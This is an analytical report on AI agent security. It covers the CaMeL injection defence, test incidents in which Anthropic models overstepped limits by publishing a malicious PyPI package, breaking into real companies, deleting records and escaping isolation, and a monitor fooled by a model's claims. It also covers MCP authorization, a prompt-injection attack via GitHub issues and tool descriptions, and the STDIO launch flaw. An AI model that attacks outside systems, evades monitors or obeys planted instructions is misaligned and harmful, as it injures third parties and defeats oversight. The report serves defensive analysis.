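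The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat, with several hundred attacks built around them. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. A typical task also required nearly three times as much model input and output. "Provable" means that the interpreter is guaranteed to apply the security policies, but the policies themselves could still be wrong.

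Losing seven tasks in a hundred is acceptable for a bank but perhaps too much for a shopping assistant. CaMeL needs a plan before the agent has read anything, which is awkward when the user says "do whatever the hotel's email asks". Frequent requests for confirmation could also train people to click "yes". CaMeL doesn't protect the content of an answer, so an attacker could still insert a false statement into a summary.

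Researchers at a model provider designed CaMeL, the strongest defence against injection described here, but it runs in the host. Google could build it into its own agents but not into Cursor's. A provider can therefore only recommend it to most of its customers.

### When tests reached real systems

Providers also test how well their models can attack computers, and they switch off the safeguards that would normally block such attacks. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing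 else as severe.

In all four incidents, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped after concluding they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems when it could not abort its task.

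Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's "confession". Anthropic's researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 transcript from various points, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now describe the fault as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

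The research model's restraint was not very reliable either. When Anthropic reran its transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new versions.

Anthropic believes a working barrier between the test machines and the internet would have prevented all four incidents. This supports NVIDIA's argument for limits outside the model. Anthropic also later checked which of its other controls would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth.

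| Control | Result in Anthropic's later tests |
|---|---|
| Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have caught two and missed the Mythos 5 incident |
| New monitors that block actions live | Catch such behaviour reliably |

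The monitor that missed Mythos 5 accepted the model's repeated statements that nothing was real. A control that relies on the model's own account can fail for the same reason as the model, so the arithmetic for overlapping controls was wrong to assume that the two fail independently. The classifiers did much better in these tests. But they look for cyberattacks, and auto mode is part of Anthropic's own host, so neither result is much evidence of how such safeguards would handle an agent in Cursor that deletes the wrong volume.

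Two other incidents had different causes. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, with the safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident at OpenAI in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, though nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Isolation failed in that case, so it can't be the only control.

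The organisations affected had no part in any of these tests. PyPI had a relevant control, which blocked some disposable email services, but the model found one it did not block.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality, but it has since added such tests. In one replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true of the replica, so it's hard to tell how they would behave in a real system.

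All such results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. On an internal measure of whether a model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a substantive choice, Mythos 5.2 scored high in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the audit overstates or understates the model's safety. OpenAI added a similar caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

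The provider also designs the tests, runs them and decides what result is good enough. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds are based on "vibes", because it doesn't specify in advance what number would cross them. Mowshowitz still thinks most of those decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) remains low.

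The evaluation group METR reached a similar verdict in October, with more serious reservations, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

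Safety that depends on limited capabilities weakens with each stronger model, and Anthropic released a stronger model less than three weeks after the review. METR's conclusion also concerns catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. That may well be right, but a car rental firm can lose its bookings without a catastrophe in that sense.

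Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic says it has since given METR better terms for the test incidents, including wide access to transcripts and permission to interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

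### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's response to the summer's incidents included a central way to stop its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The output stops within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, the models also stop, which is the right default for an emergency stop system.

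The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem. That would have been more than fast enough for Anthropic's incidents if anybody had been watching, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. It would have been too slow to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

Control Room wouldn't have applied to PocketOS in any case, since it covers OpenAI's research and not its customers' agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and release to the public. A provider could in principle cut off a customer's agent just as quickly by refusing its next request to the model. But the provider would first have to know that something was wrong, and stopping a model halfway through a database migration could itself do damage.

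### Why providers act and why they hold back

Reputation gives providers a strong motive to make their models safe. Anthropic's name was on the model in every one of its incidents, and it published transcripts and criticism of itself that few companies would volunteer. Scale also helps, because a provider pays once to improve a model and every customer benefits.

Providers also want their agents to be useful and fast, which discourages strict safeguards. Customers notice at once when an agent stops for no good reason, and may move to a competitor, but they usually never find out when a classifier has protected them. Better training can reduce both missed attacks and unnecessary stops. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. But for a fixed classifier, catching more attacks generally means interrupting more honest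 users.

These motives also lead providers to focus on particular harms. A model that helps spies or designs a pathogen would be a disaster for its provider, so the strongest classifiers guard against those uses. If an agent deletes a small firm's database, the provider gets a few days of bad press, while the firm and its customers bear the loss. Proposed laws on frontier developers also concentrate on the largest dangers, so they may do little to change this focus.

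### Actions beyond a provider's reach

Even a provider with perfect motives can see little of what its customers have allowed. Anthropic could not see what the PocketOS agent's token permitted, and no provider can restrict the permissions of a token that someone else issued.

Privacy further limits what providers can see. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because they came from its own research and testing. Customers' conversations contain trade secrets and medical records, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some businesses terms under which they keep no copy. A classifier can still screen these conversations in real time, but an investigator can't search them for patterns weeks later. More monitoring would catch more misuse, but it would also leave providers holding more of other people's confidential information.

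Open-weight models leave the widest gap because their makers can't enforce classifiers, bans or recalls on downloaded copies. These copies include the model's safety training, but users can remove much of it. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish showed that they could remove most refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, then a leading open-weight model, with less than $200 of further training. Most people who run open-weight models have ordinary reasons, such as cost or keeping data in-house. But stricter controls at Anthropic and OpenAI will push some misuse towards these models instead of preventing it.

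The two companies answer these criticisms differently, with Anthropic mostly promising to improve its own safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the summer's incidents as failures of both operational security and training. Anthropic has since increased monitoring, hardened its test environments and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. It maintains that secure infrastructure will never be enough and that a model should behave well even when everything around it fails. That is a sensible aim for training, but the 30% in the replica is a reason for deployers not to rely on such behavior when deciding how much access to give an agent today.

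OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. This suits OpenAI because it hands part of the work to others, but it also matches what each party can see and refuse. It would narrow the gap in safeguards for open-weight models when people run them on rented computers, because an inference provider can screen text and close accounts much as OpenAI does. When someone runs a model on their own machine, the first independent party able to refuse an action is usually the service that receives the request.

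## The security rules of the Model Context Protocol

Many agents use MCP to reach the services that carry out their actions, whichever company made the model. Developers download its official software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A good rule in the standard could therefore reach far more agents than a change at Railway or in Cursor, if the makers of hosts and servers follow it.

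### How a call works

An MCP host contains a client, which exchanges messages with a server. In the travel example, the client asks the hotel's server which tools it offers. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs, and the host passes this list to the model. If the model proposes "cancel_booking" with the number 4471, the client sends both to the server in a short structured message. The server carries out the call, and the host adds the result to the text the model reads.

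Tool descriptions and results can both carry prompt injections, because the model reads both. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a demonstration server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description includes an instruction for the agent to read the user's private login key first and include it in the call. The Model Context Protocol maintainers tell hosts to distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server, and to get the user's consent before any tool runs.

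Some servers are local programs that the host starts on the user's machine through a mechanism called STDIO. Others are remote, and hosts reach them over the web. MCP's authorization rules cover only the remote servers. There is a separate dispute over who should make STDIO safe.

### From first contact to a working token

MCP uses OAuth, an existing standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account with another service, without sharing a password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. When the traveller's assistant first connects to the hotel, they run as follows:

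1. The assistant sends a request without a token. The hotel's server refuses it and replies with the address of a document that names its authorization server, the system that issues tokens for the hotel. The reply should also list the scopes the assistant needs.
2. The assistant looks up the authorization server's details and records its identity.
3. The assistant identifies itself, preferably by giving a web address where its maker publishes its name and the return addresses it uses. The authorization server reads that page and checks the return address in the request against it.
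4. The assistant opens the traveller's browser at the authorization server, where she approves or refuses the access.
5. The browser brings a one-time code back to the assistant. If the response names the authorization server that sent it, the assistant compares the name with its record. It then exchanges the code for an access token, using a secret that it created beforehand, so that a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. (This precaution is known as PKCE.) The exchange also names the hotel's server as the only place where the token should work.
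6. The assistant attaches the token to every later request. Each time, the hotel's server has to check that the token is valid and was issued for that server, and that its scope covers the operation.

If the traveller also connects her assistant to a dishonest weather server, that server can't take the token it receives and use it at the hotel, because each token is bound to one server. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* also forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another service. A server that needs data from elsewhere must get its own token.

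Scopes, rather than the binding, limit what an agent can do at the right server. MCP defines how to request scopes, but each service decides which ones to offer. A hotel could offer separate scopes for reading and cancelling bookings, or a single scope for everything, much as Railway did with its tokens. If a server gives no guidance on which scopes to request, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.

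A server can also use the details of a call to decide which scope it needs. The hotel could allow ordinary cancellations but require an extra scope to cancel a twenty-room booking, which would normally send the traveller back to her browser to approve it. This is the closest MCP comes to the capabilities that Hardy wanted after the Tymshare incident. But clients should add each new scope to the ones they already have, so permissions tend to accumulate. Unless the hotel made the extra scope specific to one booking, the next twenty-room cancellation would go through without new approval.

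### What the revisions made mandatory

Authorization is still optional in the 28 July 2026 revision. The maintainers have added many requirements since 2024, but most of the new security requirements apply only to implementations that support authorization.

| Revision | Main new requirements | Optional or only recommended | Deprecated |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None on authorization | All authorization | None |
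| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, including PKCE | Authorization as a whole; automatic registration of new clients | An older web transport |
| June 2025 | Servers say where their authorization server is; tokens name the server they are for, and servers check this | Authorization as a whole | None |
| November 2025 | Clients support a second format for authorization servers' details | Authorization as a whole; identifying clients by a web address | None of note |
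| July 2026 | Clients check the authorization server's name when a response includes it, and keep credentials for different authorization servers apart; web requests state the method and tool in headers | Authorization as a whole; including that name in the response; all extensions | Automatic client registration; three little-related features called Roots, Sampling and Logging |

*Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the July additions, and *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces the earlier ones.

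A remote server "should" follow the authorization rules, which in standards language means that its developer may depart from them for a good reason. A developer who adopts them takes on dozens of binding requirements. Two other descriptions of the rules are therefore not quite right. Sohail (2026) writes in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* that the June 2025 revision mandated OAuth for all hosted servers. Mohiuddin writes in a draft submitted to the internet's standards body that the specification has no binding security requirements.

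The Model Context Protocol overview drafted for the July revision still states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The principles include user consent to every operation. A program therefore has to apply the rules, even when they are mandatory.

### What stateless requests changed

Until July 2026, a client first opened a session with a server, which gave it a session ID to include in later requests. Large services run many copies of a server, and a session tied the client to one copy unless all the copies shared their session records. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it. The maintainers made this change mainly to help services grow, but it also affects security.

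Applications must still remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest that the server create a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary input. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that a handle is only a string in the conversation, so an attacker could use prompt injection to steal or plant one. Kale concludes that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines where agents run.

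This overstates the change. The November 2025 rules already required a token with every request, even within a session. If a server checks that the basket belongs to the token's owner, a stolen basket number is useless by itself. But the risk is serious on servers that require no token. An attacker could also plant a basket number that makes the traveller's own agent act on the wrong one of her baskets, and an ownership check wouldn't catch that. Akamai, which sells security products, credits the revision with ending session hijacking but gives a similar warning about the state that applications now manage themselves.

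Servers also now have to tie each task to a user, including tasks that run for hours, because there is no longer a session to identify whose task it is. The maintainers removed the command for listing tasks because servers couldn't safely limit the list to one user's tasks without sessions. Hosts that support the MCP Apps extension have to display interactive pages from servers and keep any malicious script in those pages inside a sandbox.

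A server can now pause a call and return a question, which the host puts to the user before repeating the call with the answer. The hotel could reply that booking 4471 covers twenty rooms and ask whether to cancel them all. This could help prevent mistaken actions by combining the hotel's knowledge of the booking with the traveller's knowledge of what she wants. In the release announcement, the database company Supabase says it will be able to confirm queries that would delete data. But the server can't detect whether a person or the agent answered. For important actions, it could instead use the protocol's option to send the user to a web page outside the client. That would come close to the confirmation Crane wanted after the PocketOS deletion, as long as the agent didn't control the browser.

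### What a gateway can refuse

A gateway is a program that an organisation places in front of its MCP servers so that every call passes through it. Since July, each web request must carry two headers (labels readable without opening the message), one for the method and one for the name of the tool. A gateway can use these to let an assistant call "search" but not "delete_volume". Servers must reject any request whose headers don't match its contents, which prevents anyone from bypassing the gateway's rules by labelling a deletion as a search.

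A gateway can't tell booking 4471 from any other booking by the tool's name alone. But the July revision also lets servers choose inputs for clients to copy into extra headers, so a gateway could check the booking number as well. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a product that can also limit the rate of calls, hold some for approval and detect changes in a tool's definition. The product refuses a call if one of its components fails.

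A gateway is an enforcement point that the deployer controls. But it covers only the calls that go through it, so it would have missed the PocketOS agent's direct request to Railway.

Dhamsania recommends a gateway for anyone with more than a handful of servers, because otherwise security depends on each server's developer. Dhamsania says that Microsoft and the US National Security Agency (NSA) independently reached the same conclusion, but the NSA is more cautious. It describes security proxies designed for MCP as limited and still maturing, and advises care in using them with sensitive data.

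### The NSA's assessment

The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) appeared in May, two months before the latest revision. It concludes that MCP's security depends more on implementers' discipline than on guarantees in the protocol.

The NSA found that many implementations have no authentication, so they don't check who is calling. Those that do check often fail to distinguish permission to read from permission to change or delete. Deployers therefore can't easily give an agent only the access it needs.

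Approvals have a different weakness because a server can change after the user has approved it. The NSA cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description manipulated the agent into revealing WhatsApp messages obtained through a separate, trusted server. The July list of changes includes no rule requiring hosts to ask for approval again when a description changes. A host or gateway that stored the approved description could detect the switch.

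The NSA also criticises MCP for not requiring servers to manage the lifetime of tokens. This is slightly too harsh, because the November 2025 rules already required authorization servers to keep replacing refresh tokens (which clients use to get new access tokens) for clients that can't store a secret securely. But short-lived access tokens were, and still are, only a recommendation, so a stolen access token may work for a long time.

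The lack of audit logs may be the most important gap once something has gone wrong. MCP leaves logging to implementers, and many keep no logs or record only basic operational data. The NSA wants implementers to record every call with its exact inputs and the identities involved. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* warned in September that companies may discover only during an incident that they can't tell what an agent did or who authorised it. The July revision helps a little by standardising the names of the fields that let programs trace a request from the host through the server and beyond, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the traces. Full logs would also contain private data that would need protecting.

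Even a complete log is less useful if it doesn't distinguish an agent from its user, and Railway's didn't. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of August 2026 makes agent identity a priority. The maintainers explain that authorization today assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for absent users or delegate part of their authority to other agents. They want servers to recognise such agents through existing identity standards instead of pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

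They also plan to finish a method for tying a token to a cryptographic key. An agent that found a token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, would then also need the key, though it might find that on the same machine. These are plans for later releases, but companies can already use an optional extension to decide, through their existing login systems, which agents may reach which services. Duraphe calls this a real improvement.

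### How many servers check who is calling

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed survey, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems and sent each an MCP greeting. They kept the 7,973 that answered correctly, and a manual check of 100 of these found one mistake.

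| How the server checked callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The survey misses servers on private networks and many behind firewalls, so the percentages may not hold for MCP as a whole.

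Censys counted exposed servers differently, using a probe that requested each server's list of tools but never called one. By 28 April 2026, four days after it began scanning, it had found 12,520 services that answered without authentication. By 6 May its dataset had more than 21,000 servers, though much of that growth probably came from the scanner reaching more of the internet. About 90 of the 12,520 services had tools with names like "run_command", but Censys notes that some may be decoys or may not work. The count of 12,520 doesn't show what share of all MCP servers is open, because it excludes servers that required a token.

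Servers that use OAuth can still have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114 of them, anybody could register a new client with any return address. An attacker could register a client with their own address, send the victim a link to the genuine approval page and receive the resulting code. The researchers tested only servers with automatic client registration, so the results may not apply to all 2,428 OAuth servers. They support the maintainers' decision to deprecate that kind of registration. Under the preferred method, an attacker can still publish a page for a fake client, but not at Cursor's web address.

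Sohail's results suggest that whether a server requires authentication depends more on the hosting platform than on the individual developer. In measurements the paper dates to June 2025, Sohail tried 179 addresses from two public directories and reached 76 servers. The hosting company Smithery ran 56 of them behind its own gateway; 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required authentication and 7 were open. The sample is small, and careful developers may prefer Smithery, but the simplest explanation is that Smithery made authentication the default for all its customers.

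Requiring a token also prevents outsiders from listing a server's tools and scanning their descriptions for planted instructions. This applied to 83% of the servers Sohail reached. A customer who wants to check such a server has to get access first.

### Permitted calls that publish private code

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. The NSA describes how a user of the GitHub MCP server could give an agent broad access to all their repositories. Censys recounts how the security firm Invariant Labs showed in May 2025 that an attacker could exploit that access. The attacker posts an issue, a kind of public comment, on one of the user's public repositories, with instructions for any agent that reads it. The user later asks the agent to look at the open issues.

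The agent reads the issue, then reads private repositories, then writes what it found there into a public file. Each call carries a valid token, goes to the right server and falls within the token's scope. The user has allowed the agent to read issues, read private code and edit public files, all of which are ordinary work. The harm comes from doing them in this order while a stranger chooses what to publish, which no authorization rule in MCP prohibits.

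The model provider and the host could both have noticed the planted instruction, since both receive it, and the host can also trace it to an issue rather than the user. The host could require approval for any public post after the agent has read both a stranger's text and private material. But it would need to distinguish private repositories from public ones, and a user who sees only "edit README" in the approval box may well click "yes".

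The GitHub server can check which repositories are private, and in this case all the calls pass through it. Since requests are now stateless, it would have to keep its own record of what each user's agent had read. It also can't determine whether the user wanted to publish the material, as developers often do when they release a project. If the private text had come from an email server, the GitHub server would have received only the final edit. A gateway in front of both servers could track the whole sequence if it could identify which calls belonged to the same task.

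The host therefore seems best placed to recognise the combination, but GitHub and the deployer could prevent it more reliably. The NSA blames the blanket access, and a token limited to the one public repository would have left the agent with nothing private to publish. GitHub needs to offer such tokens, and the deployer needs to choose them. When a task requires both public and private repositories, limiting access this way is harder, and a check in the host is still necessary.

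### The case for a thin standard

The designers of MCP have good reasons to make few of its rules mandatory. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) explains that agents, tools and services differ so widely that a common protocol needs few unconditional requirements and many optional ones. A public weather service, for example, has no obvious need for a login. If MCP had required one everywhere, developers might have chosen a less strict protocol, and MCP's rules would then have protected fewer people.

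Reusing OAuth also makes sense, because new security protocols tend to contain new mistakes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* stresses that the six authorization changes in July introduced no fundamentally new concepts. Companies can connect MCP to login systems they already run. Extensions let developers try new features before the maintainers add them to the core, and a deprecated feature now stays for at least twelve months.

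Critics reply that developers skip whatever is optional. Zhou and colleagues think many implemented only what they needed to make connections work, and they want stricter rules on PKCE and client registration. The NSA compares MCP with early web protocols, which also left implementers a lot of freedom. In its example, a developer deploys a simple weather server without restrictions, and somebody later adapts it to handle sensitive data. The developer might never go back to add a login.

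The survey evidence supports the critics on how often developers leave out authentication, but it also shows the limits of making rules mandatory without testing for compliance. MCP already required clients to use PKCE and authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1 with appropriate security, yet 81 of the 119 servers tested accepted requests that left PKCE out or weakened it.

Some parties could test for compliance with MCP's security rules. The maintainers now require a matching test in their conformance suite before a change to the standard becomes final, and they score the official libraries against that suite. Hosting platforms can require authentication for every server they run, as Smithery does. Host applications such as Claude, Cursor and Codex perhaps have the most influence, because a server that all three refused to contact would lose most of its users. MCP already requires clients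 to refuse an authorization server that doesn't advertise PKCE, and hosts could also refuse remote servers that handle private data without any authorization.

A host that did this alone would break connections its customers rely on, and might lose those customers to a more permissive competitor. A mandatory rule with a fixed date would reduce that problem, since all the hosts could switch together. So the critics have the better case where remote servers hold private data or can change something, even though hosts and platforms would have to apply the rule. Public, read-only services could stay exempt.

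Such a rule would not have stopped the GitHub attack, where the agent was properly authorised, and it would not apply to local servers. Under MCP, local servers should take their credentials from the environment, which usually means settings on the user's machine. An agent that can read files or run commands there may be able to find them.

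## The dispute over who should fix MCP's local launch mechanism

MCP's authorization rules don't cover local servers, which a host has to start itself. The host reads a command from its configuration, runs it as a program on the same machine, and exchanges messages with it through STDIO. In research published on 15 April 2026, the security company OX Security called this launch step a flaw in MCP. Anthropic had already declined to change the step.

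### What OX Security reported

The official MCP libraries, called software development kits (SDKs), run the configured command before checking whether it started an MCP server. If it didn't, the developer gets an error, but the command has already run. That is harmless if the developer wrote the command. But if an application lets outsiders influence its configuration, they can run commands on the computer hosting it and reach the data and passwords stored there.

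OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the researchers ran commands on six live platforms. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains how the weak points varied. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, let any visitor add a server without logging in. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers on its website, but its computers also accepted requests to start local ones. In the coding tool Windsurf, the agent could edit its own MCP configuration, so text planted on a website could make it add a malicious server, which then started without the user's approval.

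According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, Windsurf was the only coding tool with this problem that required no action from the user. The others, including Cursor, required at least one, although the user might not know what the change contained. OX's summary and some press reports nevertheless group Cursor with Windsurf. OX also submitted a malicious test server to eleven registries, the directories where people find MCP servers, and nine accepted it.

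### Anthropic's reply and the separate fixes

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that quotes OX's full report. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design "does represent a secure default". OX's announcement also quotes the single word "expected".

In its announcement, OX also paraphrases Anthropic as saying that developers are responsible for sanitizing input (removing anything dangerous from it). The closest quotation in flyingpenguin's post comes from LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents: it is "the responsibility of the application author to validate and sanitize inputs".

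Anthropic may be partly right to call STDIO a "secure default". Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends STDIO for local servers because only the host that started the server can talk to it, whereas other programs might reach a server that listens on a network port. But this protects the connection after the launch and doesn't make the launch itself safe.

After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security notice to recommend that developers use STDIO adapters "with caution", but the libraries still launched programs the same way. OX accuses Anthropic of pushing the work onto developers.

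OX meanwhile approached the makers of affected products one by one, which was slow. It reported the LangFlow problem on 11 January but did not get a direct acknowledgement until 18 March. By publication, ten products had entries in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Status in OX Security's April list | Products |
|---|---|
| Patched | LiteLLM, Bisheng, DocsGPT |
| Maker added a warning | Upsonic |
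| Reported, no fix listed | GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Langchain-Chatchat, Jaaz, Windsurf |

SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports more than ten patched high and critical flaws, which doesn't match this list. The word "patched" can also mislead, because DocsGPT had fixed its own website but OX's advisory still listed the latest downloadable version as affected.

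Other companies, including the makers of Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot, rejected the reports. Some answered that their products exist to let users run code, and others that a sandbox contains the damage. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the computer for free, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

### Counts and estimates

OX found 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Its other headline figure, "up to" 200,000 instances, is an estimate.

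The 150 million downloads are a poor guide to how many systems are at risk. flyingpenguin gives 73 million for the official Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the official library, so installing either one may count as two downloads. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* adds that automated build systems and mirrors inflate download counts. Even OX's upper estimate is only one vulnerable instance for every 750 downloads.

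The people who run the software also cause some of the exposure. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet, though its makers designed it for local use.

### OX's four proposals

OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- The libraries would launch only servers described in a manifest (a fixed declaration of what to run), and would no longer accept any command.
- They would keep a list of permitted commands and block risky programs by default.
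- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using launch settings that can change while the application runs.
- Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

OX argues that a change in the official libraries would have protected every project built on them at once. It has some evidence that fixing applications separately doesn't work well. Its advisory lists five flaws with the same underlying cause, which other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026 in products including Cursor and LibreChat. The developers of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, had anticipated the danger, so they allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX still got past the filter in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other programs.

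The Flowise case also counts against OX's second proposal, because a list of permitted commands in the official libraries could have the same flaw. OX's example of correct use starts Python, which can run almost anything. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* argues that an attacker who supplies both the launch command and the server can use a harmless command and put the malicious code in the server.

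"Dangerous mode" has a different limit, because a library receives a command as a string of text that doesn't show whether the developer typed it or a stranger sent it. The library would have to either require the setting for every command, in which case developers would soon add it out of habit, or rely on developers to recognise the risky cases.

OX's technical post proposes a better approach, in which developers specify the allowed commands in advance and users can only choose among them. An outsider who reached the settings page could then start only what the developer had approved. This would probably have helped at Letta, which never meant to offer local servers on its website. It would have helped less at LangFlow, where adding new servers is a feature and the more obvious fault was the missing login.

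These changes also wouldn't have worked "instantly", the word OX uses, because a project gets a library's new default only when it updates. Many projects would delay an update that stopped their existing servers from launching. The fourth proposal wouldn't change the libraries. A signature from a verified developer would make a malicious server easier to trace, but wouldn't make it safe to run.

### The argument that launching programs is the point

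*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from bdtechtalks, explains that the makers who rejected OX's reports mostly cite the need for flexibility. A universal standard has to work with servers that nobody has written yet, so its maintainers avoid restricting what developers can launch.

*If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) gives the fullest version of this reply. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, accepts that OX's research is sound and that the affected products had real bugs, but objects to blaming MCP. Programming tools have run commands from configuration files for years. Jupyter, a tool for running code in notebooks, has started programs from a very similar file since about 2015. Hirschberg argues that the flaw is in any application that lets an outsider's input reach such a file.

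Hirschberg thinks it is more useful to compare how well each tool checks that the user trusts a command before running it. MCP ranks in the middle because Claude Desktop and Cursor ask for approval of each server and need a restart, while some Docker and VS Code features have no such check. The best example is direnv, which loads settings when a programmer enters a folder. It records a fingerprint of the approved file and asks for approval again after any edit.

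This comparison is fair for a programmer's own computer. But the approval step is part of Claude Desktop and Cursor, not the MCP libraries, and many of OX's cases were web applications that strangers could reach, such as LangFlow, which had no approval step for visitors.

Pointing to other tools that run commands from configuration files is also a weak defence of MCP's launch mechanism. Hirschberg describes how the Shai-Hulud worm spread through more than 795 software packages in late 2025 by using npm's install scripts, which run commands in this way. npm still runs those scripts by default, but its rival pnpm now handles them more strictly. A shared tool can therefore keep a feature that runs commands and still make it safer by default.

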